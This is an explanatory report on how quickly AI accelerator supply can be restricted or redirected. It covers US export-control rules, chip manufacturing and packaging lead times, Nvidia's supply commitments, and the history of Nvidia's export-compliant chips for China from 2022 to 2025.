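# How quickly the supply of AI chips can be redirected or restricted

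## How AI chips are made, sold and controlled

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running artificial intelligence models. Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, and the number they can get limits how large a model they can train and how many users they can serve. Governments have therefore begun to control who can have the chips. The United States began requiring licences for exports to China in 2022 and later for exports to many other countries. The United States and its allies have also restricted exports of the machines that make chips, and several governments pay companies to build chip factories at home. All of these measures take time to work. Rules take effect on a date that officials set, chips in production take months to finish, and buyers who expect a ban stock up beforehand. How quickly a government can redirect or restrict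 the supply depends on how long these delays last and how many chips buyers already own.

### The companies and the governments over them

Nvidia, the American company whose designs dominate the market, owns no chip factory. It sends the design of its H100 accelerator, introduced in 2022, to TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers, using a process listed as "4N" in the University of Tübingen's *H100* specifications, and cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. A die needs fast memory right beside it. Memory makers, chiefly in South Korea, supply this as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Advanced packaging then joins dies and HBM into one accelerator. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Server makers mount the accelerators, often eight to a machine, and cloud providers install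 the machines in data centres, where they use the computing power themselves or rent it out.

| Step | Main companies | Governments with direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Huawei | United States; China |
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML; Tokyo Electron; Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Netherlands; Japan; United States |
| Foundry | TSMC; Samsung; SMIC | Taiwan; South Korea; China |
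| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron; CXMT | South Korea; United States; China |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE; Amkor | Taiwan; United States |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron; Dell, Supermicro | Taiwan; United States |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | United States; China |

The right-hand column gives each company's home government. A plant or data centre abroad is also subject to the law of the country it is in, so TSMC's factory in Arizona operates under American law and a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia under Malaysian law. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each license exports of sensitive technology under their own laws. China's government can tell Chinese companies not to buy foreign chips that the US government would allow them to buy.

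American export law applies far beyond US territory because it covers goods as well as companies. If it applied only within US territory, the United States would have authority over Nvidia's design work but little of the manufacture of an H100.

### Who needs a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to regulate exports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does so through the Export Administration Regulations. To find out whether a shipment needs a licence, an exporter looks up the item and then checks where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

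The regulations identify controlled goods by number. Advanced chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them fall under 4A090, so an H100 is still controlled when it is installed in a server. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) first applied these controls to exports to China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them to more than 40 destinations. These include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

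The licence requirement can also depend on who receives the chips, wherever the recipient is. Since 17 November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to supply a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirmed that this requirement still applied, as exporters were still asking about it. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations, including Huawei, that face stricter rules. In 2025 it issued a rule extending such restrictions to affiliates of certain listed organisations, then suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless it extended the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

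Chips made in Taiwan come under American law through foreign direct product rules. Under these rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates certain goods made with American technology, software or tools, wherever a factory produces them. TSMC makes its chips with American software and equipment, so anyone who sends a covered chip from Taiwan to China needs an American licence. The rules apply only to specific combinations of goods, destinations, recipients and uses, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A covered foreign-made chip remains under control after a company builds it into a foreign-made board or server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

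BIS applies the same reasoning to chips that China designs for itself. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators anywhere "risks violating" US regulations because, according to Mondaq (2025), it thought they had probably been made with controlled technology and without a licence. The rules are hard to enforce inside China, so their practical force comes from what foreign companies stand to lose. A foundry that ignores BIS could lose its supply of American equipment, and a foreign cloud company could lose its supply of American accelerators.

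Foundries also may not know what a die is for, because a customer can order one without saying so truthfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips until they can show otherwise. They could originally do so by relying on a BIS-approved chip designer, a BIS-approved packaging company, or a designer that met the criteria for "authorized" status (BIS, 2026).

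### Presumption of denial and case-by-case review

A licence requirement differs from a ban, though it can have much the same effect. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default, and the applicant must give them a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they have no default and weigh each application against the stated conditions. In October 2023, BIS adopted a third policy, a presumption of approval, for many of the newly covered countries, while keeping a presumption of denial for China.

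The license review standard affects how many companies apply. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved exports of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimated that the change would bring 100 more applications a year. The new standard covers only exports from the United States, so a company that sends the same chip to China from a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

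When controls are loosened to case-by-case review, an exporter can ship chips only after it applies for a licence, supplies the required certificates and receives approval, which officials may still refuse. When controls are tightened, a company without a licence must stop shipping as soon as the requirement is in force. This difference affects any comparison of how quickly restrictions can be imposed and lifted.

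### Calculating a chip's total processing performance

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. Including it puts chips that do many less precise calculations on the same scale as chips that do fewer, more precise ones.

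For the main version of the H100, Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The regulations count performance without it, which halves the figure to 989.5 trillion operations, or 494.75 MacTOPS. The calculation is then:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long. On 64-bit numbers the H100 reaches 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of only 4,288. An exporter must use the highest result, so the H100's TPP is 15,832, about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold for the strictest control.

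Buyers could get around a single threshold by buying more chips, each slightly too weak to meet it. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added a test in 2023 based on performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more comes under the strictest control if its density is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets that density if its die is about 270 square millimetres or smaller. A lower tier of the rule also covers some less dense data-centre chips.

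TPP measures arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth, which often determines how fast an accelerator can respond to users. The H200 rule of January 2026 therefore limits both, requiring a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. National Law Review (2026) estimates that the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, that AMD's MI325X is just under the limit at 20,919, and that Nvidia's newer B200 is well over it at 36,000.

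### What "how quickly" can mean

A claim that a control took a month to work could refer to a change in the law, in deliveries or in the computers in use, and these changes can happen years apart.

A restriction takes legal effect on the day unlicensed shipments become violations. BIS can impose one very quickly because the 2018 Act exempts it from the usual duties to publish a proposal, invite comments and delay the effective date. It often issues interim final rules, which take effect before it has considered public comments. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement without a published rule. Nvidia disclosed such notices in securities filings in 2022 and 2025. The H200 rule took effect on the day it was published, while the October 2023 chip rule took effect one month after its release. When companies asked for longer notice, BIS answered that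 a six-month delay to its 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS acknowledged that short notice makes compliance harder for companies.

Companies may not have to comply with an export rule until weeks or months after it officially takes effect. BIS made its December 2024 rule effective on 2 December but gave companies until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, took effect in January 2025, but compliance was not due until 15 May, 122 days after publication. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements.

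Shipments may change before or after the law does. Buyers who see a control coming order early, so deliveries can rise during the notice period. After the control takes effect, goods may keep arriving because a savings clause lets shipments already under way finish under the old rules. The remote-access rule of November 2026, which restricts renting chips abroad to Chinese companies, allowed 30 days for this, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Smuggling can keep deliveries going for much longer. When a government loosens a control, buyers still have to wait for the licence decision and, if the seller has no finished stock, for the chips to be made.

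Installed compute, the combined power of all the accelerators in use, responds last. Suppose a country has 100,000 accelerators and receives 10,000 more each quarter. A year after a ban that stops every delivery, it would still have 100,000, ignoring breakdowns, which is 29 per cent fewer than the 140,000 it would have had without the ban. Export law mostly applies to goods when they move, and BIS's guidance of May 2026 did not require, "until further notice", that legitimate data-centre operators stop using chips they already had.

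The November 2026 rule went further by requiring data centres outside the United States that were already selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies to obtain a licence within 90 days if they wanted to continue. Such a rule can reduce the computing power available to a country's companies even if no chips are moved, so it matters whether a figure for installed compute counts the machines inside a country or those its companies can use.

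### The main US measures, 2022 to November 2026

The compliance date for the foundry rule comes from a correction by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). The last two entries come from the bureau's web page, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*.

| Date | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2022 | Letter requiring Nvidia to obtain licences for A100 and H100 exports to China and Russia | Nvidia's securities filing |
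| 7 October 2022 | First general rule on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 October 2023 | New chip thresholds and more countries; in force 17 November 2023 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more equipment; compliance from 31 December 2024 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule; compliance due 15 May 2025 | Mondaq |
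| 16 January 2025 | Checks by foundries and packaging companies; compliance from 31 January 2025 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 9 April 2025 | Letter requiring Nvidia to obtain licences for H20 exports to China | Nvidia's securities filing |
| May 2025 | Announcement that BIS would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Mondaq |
| 12 November 2025 | One-year suspension of the rule on affiliates of listed companies | Bureau of Industry and Security |
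| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200 exports to China and Macau | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-headquartered companies located abroad | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 10 July 2026 | Announcement of easier controls for the United Arab Emirates | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |

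## How long an AI server takes to make, and when its destination can still change

An accelerator takes about five to six months to make if its memory is ready in time. Assembling it into a server, shipping the server and installing it take about two more months. Near the start of that period, the chip's designer decides which product to make, but it can often wait until near the end to choose the customer. A government can therefore redirect existing chips to a different buyer within weeks, but it must wait months for manufacturers to make a different chip.

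### From wafer start to running server

Production starts when TSMC puts a blank silicon wafer into the first machine. Machines then add, pattern and etch one layer after another. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* gives a figure of about 5,000 steps. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, estimated in 2021 that advanced processes take 14 to 20 weeks. That works out to one step every 28 to 40 minutes on average, and a wafer spends much of that time waiting. Some machines process wafers in batches, but the lithography machines that print the patterns take them one at a time, so as many as 25 wafers queue together. The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus wants to process wafers singly at every step, which would shorten the cycle but use the machines less efficiently.

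TSMC describes cycle times at factories of different sizes only as short, medium or long. It rates them short at factories that can process more than 100,000 wafers a month and long at those that process about 10,000. The same chip would therefore probably take longer to make in a small new factory than at one of TSMC's main sites in Taiwan.

Memory makers produce HBM in parallel. They make wafers of memory chips, cut the wafers into chips, stack the chips and connect them vertically. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company, estimated in 2024 that this takes more than two quarters from wafer start to finished product, which is longer than TSMC needs for the logic wafer. Meanwhile, other suppliers make the substrate (the small circuit board underneath the chip), the server's ordinary processors and its networking equipment. The HBM and logic wafer estimates predate the accelerators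 of 2026, so they are useful for comparing stages but not for scheduling a delivery.

Advanced packaging can begin only when both the dies and the HBM have arrived. The Semiconductor Industry Association put packaging and testing at about six weeks for an ordinary chip. CoWoS is more complicated, so six weeks is probably a minimum for an accelerator. Manufacturers test the parts before and after joining them, because one bad part can ruin an expensive package. If a package has ten parts, each with a 99 per cent chance of working, only about 90 per cent of packages will work. Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said in a speech reported by the Taipei Times that the company must keep its yield (the share of good units) above 90 per cent to avoid financial losses.

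Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the accelerators into servers. A server usually has eight accelerators, but Nvidia's largest Blackwell system has 72, which share a liquid-cooled rack with 36 ordinary processors. Server makers rarely publish assembly times. It is reasonable to assume two to four weeks for assembly and testing and one week for air freight and customs, but no published measurements support these estimates.

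Installation times have fallen recently. Nvidia said in November 2026 that its largest cloud customers had brought systems based on Vera Rubin, its newest platform, into service in about a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That was half the time the previous generation took. Nvidia presumably counted from delivery to a data centre that already had enough power and cooling.

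A buyer without such a building waits much longer. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia describes the expansion of land, buildings and power supply as a "multi-year process". In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee leases at a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use. It expects the first of nine phases in its fiscal year 2029, which begins around February 2028, so the first building should open roughly 18 to 29 months after the agreement. For a country that has just gained permission to import accelerators, construction may therefore take longer than the whole of chip manufacturing.

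### The longest path

TSMC and the memory makers work in parallel, and packaging can begin only when both have finished. If they started on the same day, the HBM would be ready last, after 26 weeks or more. Packaging and testing then take six weeks, server assembly two to four, shipping one and installation four, for a total of 39 to 41 weeks, or about nine months.

Memory makers can shorten the production time by starting early. If the HBM is finished by the time the logic dies are ready, the longest path is through the logic wafer and takes 27 to 35 weeks, or six to eight months. This requires memory makers to start at least 6 to 12 weeks before TSMC. A memory shortage removes this head start, so it can delay accelerators even after TSMC has finished the dies.

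Delivery is also faster when a manufacturer can fill an order from stock. A buyer who takes over a finished server waits only for shipping and installation, which take about five weeks on the same assumptions. A government can therefore shorten a delivery more if it can still change a server's destination late in production.

### When the product and the customer become fixed

Until TSMC starts a wafer, it can use that production slot for any chip design that suits the same process. After that, it can't turn a wafer of Nvidia chips into AMD chips or phone processors, because each design needs its own masks, the stencils that carry the pattern. Converting the production line to another process takes longer than switching designs.

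A few choices stay open after wafer start. Nvidia's H100 and H200 use the same logic die with different memory, so the company can leave the choice between them until packaging. Once TSMC has bonded the memory in place, nobody can economically replace it with another kind. A designer can also use a die to make a weaker product than it had planned, but not a stronger one, by switching off parts of the chip or limiting its connections. Nvidia did this for some of the chips it sold to China.

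How late a chip's customer can change depends on who ordered the chip. Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, so they have in effect chosen the user before production begins. Nvidia sells the same accelerator to many companies and can choose the customer later. According to its annual report, it delivers its data-centre products as "rack-scale systems, subsystems, or modules". A server maker can put a module into almost any customer's machine, but a finished rack may follow one cloud company's specifications for power, cooling and networking, and another buyer would need parts of it rebuilt. A standard eight-accelerator server avoids most of these problems, so its maker can sell it to almost anyone who has somewhere to run it.

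| Stage | Duration | Basis | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before wafer start | Depends on the queue | Orders ahead | Product, customer and address |
| Logic wafer, first step to finished wafer | 14–20 weeks | Semiconductor Industry Association | Type of memory, performance grade, customer and address |
| HBM, wafer start to finished stack (in parallel) | More than 26 weeks | TrendForce | Which compatible accelerator uses it |
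| Packaging and testing | At least 6 weeks | Semiconductor Industry Association | Performance grade (downwards only), customer and address |
| Server assembly and testing | 2–4 weeks | Assumption | Customer, with some rebuilding; address |
| Shipping | 1 week | Assumption | Address; customer if the server is standard |
| Installation | About 4 weeks | Tom's Hardware | Address, if the owner dismantles and ships the server again |

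Legal limits on changing a server's destination may apply earlier than the technical ones. An export licence typically names the recipient, so an exporter who finds a new customer abroad may need a new licence even if the server does not need to be altered. A sales contract can also require a company to deliver to the original buyer, unless a government order prevents it.

### Half a million unfinished accelerators

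When a government orders a company to stop supplying a chip, the factories are full of unfinished ones. Little's law, which the American operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, gives their number:

work in process = output rate × cycle time

The law applies to long-run averages, provided that units enter production as fast as they leave it. A manufacturer that finishes 100,000 accelerators a month, with a cycle time of five months from wafer start to tested chip, has this many in production:

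100,000 × 5 = 500,000

The same formula works for each stage. If making the logic wafer takes three and a half months and packaging and testing take one and a half, about 350,000 of the accelerators are still on wafers and 150,000 are in packaging or testing. Each month that servers then spend in assembly, shipping and installation adds another 100,000 accelerators that are finished but not yet running.

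Growth in output raises the number of accelerators in production, because the factory starts more chips than it finishes. Nvidia's revenue rose 20 per cent between the quarters ending in July and October 2026. If accelerator output grew at that rate too, about 584,000 would be in production instead of 500,000. TSMC's real volume is larger than in this example. Jun He said that TSMC used about 10 million HBM chips a quarter. If he meant complete stacks, and each accelerator used eight, as Nvidia's B200 does, that would be enough for roughly 400,000 accelerators a month.

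A company's options for its unfinished chips depend on what the government has forbidden. If the government bans only exports to one country, the company can still finish all the chips and sell them elsewhere. If the chips are a standard product and many other buyers are waiting, the company may lose little revenue, and those buyers get their chips sooner. Legal deliveries to that country can stop at once, even though the factories keep producing as before.

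A chip designed for the banned market is much harder to sell. In April 2025, Nvidia's chip for China, the H20, became subject to an export licence requirement. As a result, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The charge included purchase obligations because Nvidia still owed its suppliers for goods and capacity it had ordered.

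If the company expects a licence or a new buyer, it can ask the foundry to pause wafers at a suitable step, or it can store finished dies before packaging. Storing dies lets it choose the memory later and saves scarce HBM for other products, but it ties up money in a product that loses value quickly, since designers now release new AI chips almost every year. If none of these options is worthwhile, the company can scrap the unfinished chips and use the remaining capacity for something else.

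A ban on production works more slowly than a ban on exports. Suppose a government forbids a foundry to start new wafers for a customer but lets it finish those already in production. Deliveries continue at 100,000 a month for five months and then stop. If the government later lifts the ban, the first new chips appear five months after wafer starts resume. A one-month ban therefore causes a one-month gap in deliveries five months later. If the government also makes the foundry destroy the unfinished wafers, the customer loses up to five months of output, even if the ban ends the next day.

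### Starting a new product

A company that loses the market for one chip may want to make another. The first finished unit of the new chip takes a full production cycle, and the factory then needs more time to reach full output. Jun He said at a conference in Taipei in September 2025 that TSMC must now take packaging for a new AI chip from zero to peak output in three quarters. According to the Taipei Times, he called this a 30 per cent reduction, which implies that it used to take about 13 months. He said customers used to replace their chips every two or three years and now want to go from design to mass production within a year.

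If output rises steadily from zero to 100,000 a month over nine months, the factory makes 450,000 units in that time, half as many as it would at full output. Yield problems would reduce the number further. TSMC also has to prepare before the ramp begins. In the past it bought and installed packaging equipment before customers had finished their designs, and it often had to adjust the equipment afterwards. A government that asks for a different chip therefore cannot count on full output nine months after its request, because the ramp begins only when the design and the packaging line are ready.

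Nvidia had prepared for the ramp of Vera Rubin and called it the fastest in its history. Vera Rubin brought in almost $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, less than a fifth of the company's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for that quarter. Older products accounted for most of the rest, so the changeover took more than one quarter even with that preparation.

### Why customers wait longer than production takes

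Cycle time starts when a chip enters production, but a customer's lead time starts with the order and so includes the wait for a production slot. Little's law can also give the lead time. Suppose customers are waiting for 1.2 million accelerators, and the manufacturer delivers 100,000 a month in the order that customers placed their orders. A new customer would wait 12 months, with seven months before the wafers start and five months in production. If TSMC cut the cycle time to four months but still delivered 100,000 a month, the customer would still wait about 12 months. A lasting reduction would require higher output or fewer orders ahead in the queue.

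Nvidia was in this position throughout 2026. Its annual report lists "long manufacturing lead times" among the company's main risks, and earlier reports disclosed lead times of more than 12 months during shortages. In the July 2026 filing, Nvidia reported that it was "currently experiencing certain supply constraints". Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, expected demand to exceed supply through at least the fiscal year ending in early 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive.

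In August 2026 Kress forecast that Nvidia's revenue would grow by roughly 70 per cent in fiscal 2028 with the supply available, while customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling, SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) reported. In November Nvidia raised its forecast to 75 per cent. If customers' forecasts stayed the same, about an eighth of the demand would go unmet. The shortfall may be smaller, because customers who expect a shortage sometimes ask for more than they need, and Nvidia warns that estimates of demand can be inaccurate.

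Wafers, packaging and memory have all been scarce, though TSMC has expanded some lines much faster than others. It expects to ship 11 times as many wafers for AI accelerators in 2026 as in 2022, or growth of about 82 per cent a year. The combined capacity of its N5 and N3 process families is growing by only 25 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC can increase accelerator output on those lines faster than that only by shifting capacity from phone processors and other products.

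TSMC's CoWoS capacity is growing by 80 per cent a year over the same five years, almost as fast as its shipments of accelerator wafers, but Nvidia has still looked for more packaging elsewhere. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reported that in November 2026 Nvidia announced agreements worth almost $3 billion with Amkor, an American packaging company, and a further expansion at the Taiwanese company SPIL. The Taiwanese manufacturer Kinsus will increase the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than three and a half times its previous level.

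By late 2026 memory seems to have been the hardest part to secure. Nvidia attributed the latest rise in its supply commitments mainly to multiyear memory contracts. The server makers Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had to compete for components and quoted their customers longer waits for AI servers, according to Manufacturing Dive. The commitments themselves, which cover both supplies and production capacity, grew almost eightfold in a year:

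| End of quarter | Nvidia's supply commitments | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | Fortune (2026) |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | Fortune |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | Nvidia |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | Nvidia |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | Tom's Hardware |

Of the $390 billion, $69 billion falls due by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion later. Three months earlier, Nvidia had committed $87 billion for fiscal 2028. Its revenue and profit margin imply that the products it sold in the quarter to October cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than three years of sales, but Nvidia expects to grow and so use them up sooner.

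These sums show how much future production already has a buyer. They don't measure lead times, since Nvidia can reserve capacity years before it needs a particular chip. A government that wants more accelerators for its own companies has to get them from Nvidia, persuade suppliers to break or renegotiate contracts, or wait for new capacity.

Nvidia has more freedom to change the product than one might expect from the size of its commitments. They cover "current and future product architectures", and in some cases Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust an agreement before placing a firm order, though it may have to pay for the change. Nvidia also warns investors that it may be unable to reduce its commitments if demand falls. It therefore has a strong financial reason to keep production going and look for buyers elsewhere when a new export rule closes one market.

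## Nvidia's chips for China, 2022 to 2025: bans, redesigns and a reversal

Between August 2022 and April 2025, the US government stopped Nvidia three times from selling China the best accelerators it was still allowed to export. The first two times, Nvidia had a weaker chip ready within two to four months because it could adapt silicon that TSMC was already producing. The third time, it had no substitute. The government reversed that decision about three months later, but by then Nvidia had given up its production slots, and Beijing soon began discouraging Chinese companies from buying.

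### The letter of August 2022

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100, then its main data-centre accelerator, or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. The requirement was "effective immediately", according to the securities filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*.

BIS imposed the requirement with an "is informed" letter. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022), BIS can send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a military user, but it rarely did so at the time. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS had to write separately to AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. Nobody else learns of the requirement unless the recipient discloses it, which Nvidia did five days later. It warned investors that it could lose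 up to $400 million in sales (McGregor, 2022, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*).

Chinese buyers lost access at once, but within a week the US government let Nvidia continue the exports it needed to finish developing the H100. It also let Nvidia handle orders for other markets through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023.

The letter also covered future chips, but only those that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of their connections to other chips, according to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*. Nvidia could therefore comply by reducing either one. Nvidia learned of these limits 42 days before BIS published a general rule based on the same two measures.

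### The A800 and H800

BIS released that rule on 7 October 2022, and its chip controls took effect 14 days later. A chip needed a licence if it met two limits at once:

- performance of at least 4,800, calculated in the same way as TPP
- interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with others, of at least 600 gigabytes per second

The A100 reached both limits. It performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia lowered the interconnect speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the computing speed the same and named the new chip the A800. Reuters reported the chip on 7 November 2022, 31 days after the rule and 73 days after the letter. Nvidia told Reuters that production had begun in the third quarter.

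The redesign was quick because the A100's interconnect has 12 separate links, each carrying 50 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could reach 400 by using only eight of them, without a new die, new masks or different memory. TSMC needs 14 to 20 weeks to process an advanced wafer, but Nvidia was offering the A800 about ten weeks after the letter. Unless TSMC worked much faster than usual, the first A800s came from wafers it had started before the letter arrived.

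The H800, a version of the H100 with the same 400-gigabyte limit, took longer. Reuters reported it on 21 March 2023, more than five months after the rule. Although the redesign was no harder, Nvidia had few chips to adapt because the H100 had entered full production only in the autumn of 2022.

A slower interconnect matters most when a company trains one large model on thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Engineers can reduce the slowdown by arranging the work so that chips communicate less, or calculate while they wait for data. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report of December 2024. The export rules had created some extra work for its engineers, but each chip still matched the H100's arithmetic performance at the precisions used for AI.

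### Why BIS replaced the interconnect limit

By October 2023, US officials had concluded that chips just below the interconnect limit could still train advanced models. On 17 October, BIS issued a rule that removed the limit and applied the strictest control to any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The A800 and H800 then needed a licence regardless of their interconnect speed.

Without the interconnect limit, Nvidia could have divided a powerful processor into several smaller ones, each with a TPP just under 4,800, and connected them at full speed. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains that BIS prevented this with the performance-density test, which sets a limit of 5.92 for the strictest control. Splitting a chip into two equal parts reduces its TPP and its area by the same proportion, so its density stays the same. To get below the density limit, a designer has to use more silicon for each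 unit of performance, which makes a large computer more expensive to build and run.

BIS added a lower tier for data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. It was more lenient towards products for other uses, such as powerful gaming cards. Exporters of these products could notify BIS and learn within 25 days whether they needed a licence, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, which describes the amendments of March 2024.

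The published rule gave companies 31 days before the chip controls took effect, but on 23 October, six days into that period, the government told Nvidia that they applied immediately to its data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. This ended legal sales of the A800 after less than a year and of the H800 after seven months. It also removed most of the period in which Chinese buyers could have rushed to take delivery.

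### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside both tiers. It performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the lower tier's first threshold of 2,400. If its die has the same area as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, its performance density is 2.9, below the second threshold of 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect, GB per second | Density | Licence for China under October 2022 rule | Licence for China under October 2023 rule |
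|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

A buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic performance of one H100. But because BIS had dropped the interconnect limit, Nvidia could restore the full interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the H20 memory bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Bandwidth matters for generating text because the chip must repeatedly read the language model's parameters from memory. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running finished models. Most people in the Chinese industry still considered it the best option for that purpose in 2025, according to Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China's Mixed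 Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*.

The H20 took longer to reach customers than the A800 had. Reuters reported in November 2023 that Nvidia had postponed the launch because server makers were having trouble integrating the chip. The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H800's 80, so Nvidia couldn't make it by limiting H800s it had already packaged. It had to make the change before packaging, which takes at least six weeks. On 21 February 2024 Nvidia said it had started shipping alternatives to China that needed no licence. Buyers had to wait until 2024 for the H20, although *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Hails China's AI Innovation* (Liu and Zheng, 2025) dates its launch to 2023, when news of the chip first circulated.

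| US measure | Days until it bound Nvidia | Replacement | Months from measure to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 26 August 2022 | 0 | A800, reported 7 November 2022 | 2.4 |
| Rule of 7 October 2022 | 14 | A800; H800, reported 21 March 2023 | 1.0; 5.4 |
| Rule of 17 October 2023 | 6 | H20, shipping by 21 February 2024 | 4.2 |
| Letter of 9 April 2025 | 0 | No direct replacement by the end of August 2025 | – |

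In the 957 days between the two letters, Chinese buyers spent 73 days waiting for the A800 and 121 waiting for the H20, a total of 194 days, or about 20 per cent of the time. For the rest, they could legally buy an Nvidia accelerator designed to comply with the rules. These figures slightly understate the waits, because they treat each one as ending when the chip was first reported or shipped, not when customers could get it in large numbers.

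The controls lowered the quality of the chips more than they interrupted the supply. TrendForce estimates that Nvidia sold about one million H20s in 2024. That many H20s have the arithmetic performance of about 150,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 1.2 million.

### The letter of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China or to companies headquartered there. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's filing for the quarter to 27 April. BIS thereby restored interconnect bandwidth, a criterion it had dropped 18 months earlier, and added memory bandwidth.

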